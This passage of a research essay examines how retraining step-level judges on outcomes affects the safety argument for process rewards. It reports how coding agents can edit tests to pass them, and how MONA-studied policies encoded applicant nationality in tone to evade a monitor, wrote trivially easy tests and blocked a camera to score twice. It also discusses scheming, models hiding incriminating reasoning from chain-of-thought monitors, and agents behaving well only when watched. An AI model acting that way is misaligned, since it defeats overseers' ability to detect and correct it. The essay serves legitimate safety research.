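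Suppose the correct checking rule is one of 1,024 candidates. A judge that follows the majority of the candidates still consistent with the labels eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. A judge that must never accept a faulty step can accept only what all remaining candidates accept. Each mistake might then eliminate just one candidate, so the judge could make 1,023 mistakes, all of them rejections of good work. In the example that proves this, each candidate rejects exactly one solution, different for each candidate. If the judge is allowed to accept one faulty solution, it makes at most 1 mistake in this example.

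Balcan and colleagues calculate the best possible trade-off for any set of candidate rules H. If a soundness mistake costs a and a completeness mistake costs b, the lowest total cost that a deterministic judge can guarantee is

D(H) = max over x of min[a + D(H if x is faulty), b + D(H if x is sound)],

where x ranges over the steps on which the candidates disagree, and D is zero once they all agree. The judge chooses which mistake to risk, and the worst case decides which steps it meets. With the 1,024 rules that each reject one solution, the result is the smaller of a and 1,023b.

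These limits apply to any sequence of attempts, including one designed to make the judge fail, so they still hold under distribution shift. However, they require a correct label after every mistake.

The paper also uses the judge to filter a generator's steps one at a time. Whenever the judge rejects a step, the generator writes another candidate. If each step has a 50% chance of being correct, the chance that all steps in a ten-step solution are correct can be as low as 0.1%. A good judge raises that chance sharply, but its decisions also affect what the generator writes next.

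That is why the guarantee requires training on attempts that the judge itself induces. Imagine a generator that writes ordinary steps until the judge rejects a correct one, after which it often proposes a particular false step. A perfect judge never rejects a correct step, so transcripts collected with one never contain the false step. A judge trained on those transcripts will sometimes reject a correct step and trigger the false one, which it has no labelled example of. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for a suitable set of rules and such a generator, a judge trained on m perfect transcripts either rejects good steps at a constant rate or has a soundness error of at least order d/m, where d measures the complexity of the set of rules. Training on the judge's own interactions reduces soundness error to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, with completeness error of about d/m.

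A refresh should therefore use labels on what the policy writes under the current judge's scores, since expert-supervised attempts may not contain the same faults. The theorem doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning, because it assumes a generator that reacts to verdicts within a problem but starts each new problem unchanged. It also assumes that the oracle is never wrong and that the correct rule is among the candidates. The paper leaves noisy labels and efficient algorithms as open problems.

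The number of labels is another obstacle. If a problem has ten steps, each candidate step has a 50% chance of being correct, and there is a 5% allowance for failure, the training algorithm may try 11 candidates per step and need up to 110 oracle labels for that problem. Stored solutions can replace the oracle if they include every correct route, but few problems have a small enough number of correct routes to list them all.

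### How to check a refresh

A developer can test each new judge in five ways before letting it set rewards:

1. Keep a set of human-labelled solutions that no judge ever trains on, and add attempts from the current policy each round. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) kept 150 examples apart in this way. Its researchers inspected all 450 automatic step labels and corrected 46. Reviewing labels is quicker than writing them from scratch, but a reviewer who sees the automatic label first may let a plausible mistake stand.
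2. Measure missed faults separately for solutions with right and wrong answers, along with the share of sound solutions accepted. Otherwise a judge could find every fault by rejecting everything.
3. Rescore exploits from all earlier rounds, in case the judge has forgotten any.
4. Reword recent solutions without changing their mathematics and compare the scores, as Tiwari and colleagues did. Rewording the starting policy's solutions too would show whether training has made the scores more dependent on style.
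5. Train a fresh policy against the new judge, with no answer reward, and have people read its highest-scoring attempts. The current policy needs a short trial as well, in case it relapses into an old exploit.

The second check matters most after the judge is retrained on outcome labels. Suppose the judge passes or fails each solution in a held-out set of 400 sound solutions with right answers, 100 unsound ones with right answers and 500 unsound ones with wrong answers.

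| Measure | Before the refresh | After the refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions passed | 340 of 400 | 380 of 400 |
| Unsound but right, passed by mistake | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Unsound and wrong, passed by mistake | 100 of 500 | 40 of 500 |
| Verdicts that match the final answer | 78% | 92% |
| Faulty solutions missed, all together | 23% | 20% |

Outcome accuracy rises by 14 points, and the overall rate of missed faults falls slightly. But the judge now passes twice as many unsound solutions that reach the right answer, so it penalizes a policy less often for writing them. With 100 such solutions, each measured rate has a standard error of four or five points, so a rise from 40% to 80% is clearly real, but a rise from 40% to 45% could be chance.

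Once the labels exist, the first four checks require only scoring, so a developer can run them after every refresh and use the fresh policy only for major changes to the judge. If the result in the second row gets worse, the developer can return to the previous judge while people label some of the solutions with correct answers that the new judge passed.

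## What does retraining on outcomes do to the safety argument for process rewards?

Some researchers favour process rewards for reasons of safety rather than accuracy. They hope a policy rewarded for acceptable steps won't learn to get results by unacceptable means. A judge retrained on outcomes may no longer provide that protection.

### The case for approving steps

The research organisation Ought (2022) illustrated the case for supervising process by comparing two ways to build an adviser on business decisions. One trains on long-term returns and so favours actions that look good in hindsight. The other imitates actions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers good in advance. Ought preferred the second partly because it suits tasks whose outcomes aren't available for training, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. Ought also argued that,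 in the long term, this approach avoids the catastrophes that could follow if powerful systems learned to game outcome measures.

In the strict form of the argument, a policy is rewarded only for steps that an overseer approves. It gets no reward for reaching a result by means the overseer would reject, so training doesn't strengthen those means.

Part of the worry is why a policy behaves well. Training gaming means behaving well in training because that earns reward. For example, a coding agent might leave its tests alone only because it has worked out that a grader checks for changes to them. Scheming is training gaming to pursue hidden aims, such as behaving well so that developers won't retrain the agent and will give it more access. Reward hacking requires no such motive, since a policy can do it out of habit, without understanding how training works.

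Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, the first of which is that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers. Process rewards are most directly relevant to this claim. They help much less against an agent that already schemes, since it can write steps that any overseer would approve.

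### A coding agent that edits its tests

Suppose an agent has to fix a function that fails one of its tests. It can repair the function or change the test's expected value to match the function's wrong output. The outcome label is 1 if every test passes.

Suppose also that the policy's only reward is the judge's step scores. The judge learned from human labels, so it initially scores editing the test far below repairing the function, but a few attempts edit the test anyway. Attempts that repair the function pass 40% of the time, and attempts that edit the test always pass. If each refresh moves a step's score halfway towards the pass rate of the attempts that contain it, the scores change as follows.

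| | Repair the function | Edit the test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score before any refresh | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Attempts that pass | 40% | 100% |
| Score after one refresh | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Score after two refreshes, at the same pass rates | 0.475 | 0.80 |

One refresh reverses the ranking, and the next policy update makes edits more common. Earlier steps on the same path, such as opening the test file to look for the expected value, also score higher because they now tend to precede a pass. The policy never received a reward for passing the tests, but the refreshed judge rewards steps that tend to lead to passes. The result is also worse than in the baker's problem, where the final answer was correct, because the function is still broken.

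PRIME and Tango reward the policy directly for outcomes, so the strict safety argument for process rewards doesn't apply to them. A low step score can still penalize the policy for editing a test, but retraining the judge on outcomes weakens that penalty. In PRIME, the penalty was never separate from the outcome reward, because the token rewards act on average like another reward for the predicted outcome.

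Retraining on outcomes can teach the judge to reward test edits only if the agent can fool the outcome check with them and no other label counts against them. A human step label in the retraining data could count against them, as could a rule that gives no reward to any attempt that changes a test file. Some edits must also reach the retraining batch. If the judge's low scores eliminate them before the first retraining, the judge has no passing edits to learn from.

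Freezing the judge isn't safe either, because policies can exploit a fixed judge, as they did with one-sentence solutions in Tiwari and colleagues' work. Refreshing the judge helps when the outcome check is reliable. If the developer runs the tests from a clean copy that the agent can't change, attempts that edit the tests fail, and the same refresh lowers the edit's score from 0.20 to 0.10. It would also correct a judge that had overrated such edits from the start. Another option is to retrain the judge on approval that people or models give without knowing the results, and one line of research has tested how much withholding the results matters.

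### Approval without results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed to separate foresight from results. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the task. The overseer mustn't base r_A on what actually happened afterwards.

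MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the policy needs at least two steps and no single step is enough. Editing a test is an example, since the edit earns reward only when the tests run later. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding experiment below, for example, the policy could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

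In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the policy learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA policy earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Of the measured cases, this is the closest to the agent that edits its tests, although the policy wrote weak tests instead of corrupting good ones.

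The second setting was a loan application. The policy first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the policy encoded nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances doubtfully, then scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. The MONA policy made about the best decisions possible without knowing nationality.

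The third was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking, even with a lot of noise.

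### When approval depends on outcomes

In another loan experiment, which bears directly on refreshing, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with a measured result. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the reward it earned served as the approval for the rewrite. The policy soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the frozen model detected it. Short-sighted training made no difference once the approval depended on results.

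Monte Carlo step labels come from the same kind of procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues cite *Math-Shepherd* among the methods that MONA rules out.

They also rank six ways to construct approval, from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself, and approves actions that would help it do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action is, without seeing what the agent does next.
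3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the reward.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer approves according to the result.
6. The overseer uses the real result, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

A retrained judge has a problem similar to that of the third option. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the developer never wanted this. The overseer would then approve the hack. A judge retrained on passing attempts learns that edited tests predict a pass, and its score doesn't reveal the reason.

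Repeatedly updating the judge on outcomes can lead to the same behavior as training the model directly on long-term reward. *MONA* proves that if r_A is the expected future reward under some policy π, the short-sighted policy trained on it does at least as well as π by the measured reward. Re-estimating r_A from the new policy's results and training again amounts to policy iteration, a textbook algorithm. With exact estimates in a finite environment, policy iteration reaches the highest measured reward available. If editing tests earns the most, the model will therefore learn to do it, even though each round of training looks only one step ahead. A real judge is never exact, and the developer may stop early, but repeated updates still push the model toward whatever earns the most measured reward. The raters in *MONA*'s main experiments were fixed models, so those experiments don't show how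 fast this would happen.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned overseers in the grid with the camera. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to a hack, and the difference between the two probabilities was used as the approval.

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
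| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows come from results that Google DeepMind released. The last row is hard to interpret because Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original. The agent usually failed at the task, so there was little opportunity to see whether it would hack. Heath attributes the result to too little training. The overseer also had a label for hacking, which a developer who retrains on outcomes alone wouldn't have.

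### What it costs to ignore results

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, accepts the core of the safety argument. If auditors judge each proposed step before anyone carries it out, and each update affects only the thinking since the previous step, then training can't reward a policy for seizing a little power unnoticed and doing better as a result. He objects that this leaves the harder problem unsolved and that its drawbacks may be ruinous.

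Byrnes suspects that a system trained only to pass audits might achieve nothing significant, because the auditor knows too little to judge its proposals. Suppose a model is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. This could be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Finding the proposal reasonable isn't enough, because the model is trained to pass the audit rather than to make the project succeed. The auditor would have to pick the one useful proposal out of a thousand or a million that look much the same.

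Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA gives up good strategies that people wouldn't understand. Retraining the judge on outcomes is an obvious way to recover some of them. After enough projects, the judge would learn which emails to suppliers tend to precede a working aeroplane. But it would learn in the same way which edits tend to precede a passing test, including edits that game the test. The outcomes that make the judge more useful would therefore also lead it to reward the multi-step reward hacking that MONA is meant to prevent, and the judge can't tell good strategies from hacks without some further label. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems and recommend closer monitoring instead.

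Byrnes's harder problem is close to scheming. To predict an auditor's verdict, a policy needs expectations about what its actions will lead to. Training might therefore give it preferences about the future. Those preferences would help it pass audits until a very unfamiliar situation, where they would lead it to behave differently and correction might come too late. Outcome labels would probably make this worse, since they tie reward to what happens and not only to what an auditor expects. Byrnes restricts his argument to systems built on a particular kind of reinforcement learning, and says it may not apply to language models.

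### Tasks without any outcome label

Some tasks are too long or too hard for anyone to check the result in time for training. A thirty-year forecast is an extreme case, and a research plan that takes two years to carry out is a more common one. A developer can't retrain a judge on outcomes that don't exist yet, so outcomes on these tasks can't influence the model through updates to the judge. The difficulty of checking such results in time was half of Ought's reason for supervising process.

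The judge still goes out of date, and the developer has to update it with other labels, such as human or model verdicts on individual steps. The safety argument then depends entirely on how well the labellers can foresee what a step will lead to. Byrnes grants that such training teaches a policy to write proposals that look better than they are, and possibly to mislead auditors about things they can't check. He considers this much less dangerous than teaching it to act on the world unobserved. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which is sound but becomes more difficult as the work gets harder.

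Developers may also be tempted to substitute an outcome that arrives sooner. They might count a research plan as successful if a reviewer accepts it, or a forecast as successful if its first-year figures are accurate. Retraining the judge on these early outcomes lets outcomes influence the model's rewards again, through a check that is easier to fool than a test suite.

### Private reasoning and visible work

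The safety argument originally covered the whole chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, the announcement that accompanied *Let's Verify Step by Step*, listed reasoning "endorsed by humans" as a benefit of process supervision.

OpenAI now advises the opposite, that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because monitors read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour. If the reward depends on it, a model may learn to leave out the incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that omits this. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines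 for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that keeping the reasoning from graders is one of them. It is a recommended practice, and OpenAI expects its guidelines to change.

Developers can break the rule by accident. In training runs for recent OpenAI models, graders had read the chain of thought. OpenAI examined whether this damaged monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

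The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The policy hid its use of nationality from a monitor whose verdict affected its reward. But in one run Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality was rewarded, and the policy still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The penalty therefore can't have been the main cause of the hiding.

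Under the guideline, a step judge can still score visible work, such as a written proof, a program or the commands an agent runs, but it shouldn't score private reasoning. The judge in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* does so when it grades slices of a model's long thinking before the answer. Many of the mathematics policies trained with PRIME or Tango write a single text that is both the solution and the reasoning, so a developer who grades it has no ungraded reasoning left to monitor.

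A judge that doesn't see the coding agent's private reasoning can still see a change to the test file, and OpenAI's guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. But some tests are wrong, and correcting one can be good work. The private reasoning might reveal whether the agent checked the specification or only tried to make the test pass, and a monitor may read it and alert a person. If the developer then uses the monitor's alerts as labels for the next refresh, the reasoning indirectly affects the reward, and training again rewards the policy for hiding its intentions.

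### Measuring training gaming

The experiments on PRIME, Tango, *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, STRIDE and APRM measured accuracy, and sometimes how well the judge found errors, but not training gaming. *MONA* and Heath's follow-up measured reward hacking, but they used approval that didn't change as the policy learned. None of these studies tested training gaming under an updated step judge, though other researchers may have.

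Counting hacks alone could miss a policy that games its training, because such a policy can behave perfectly while it expects a grader to look. One design would train two copies of a coding agent, one against a judge updated on test results and the other against a judge updated on approval given without seeing those results. Both agents would be able to edit their test suite. The researchers would then give each agent new tasks, half with a credible sign that a grader would inspect the changes and half with a credible sign that nobody would. If an agent edited the tests more often when told nobody would look, that would suggest it had behaved well to get the reward. It wouldn't establish scheming, which also requires evidence of a hidden aim.

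An agent might recognise both halves as a test and behave well throughout. In its guidelines, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise a test and set a level at which training stops. Researchers would need the same measurement here, since a low rate of edits means little if the agent knew it was being watched.
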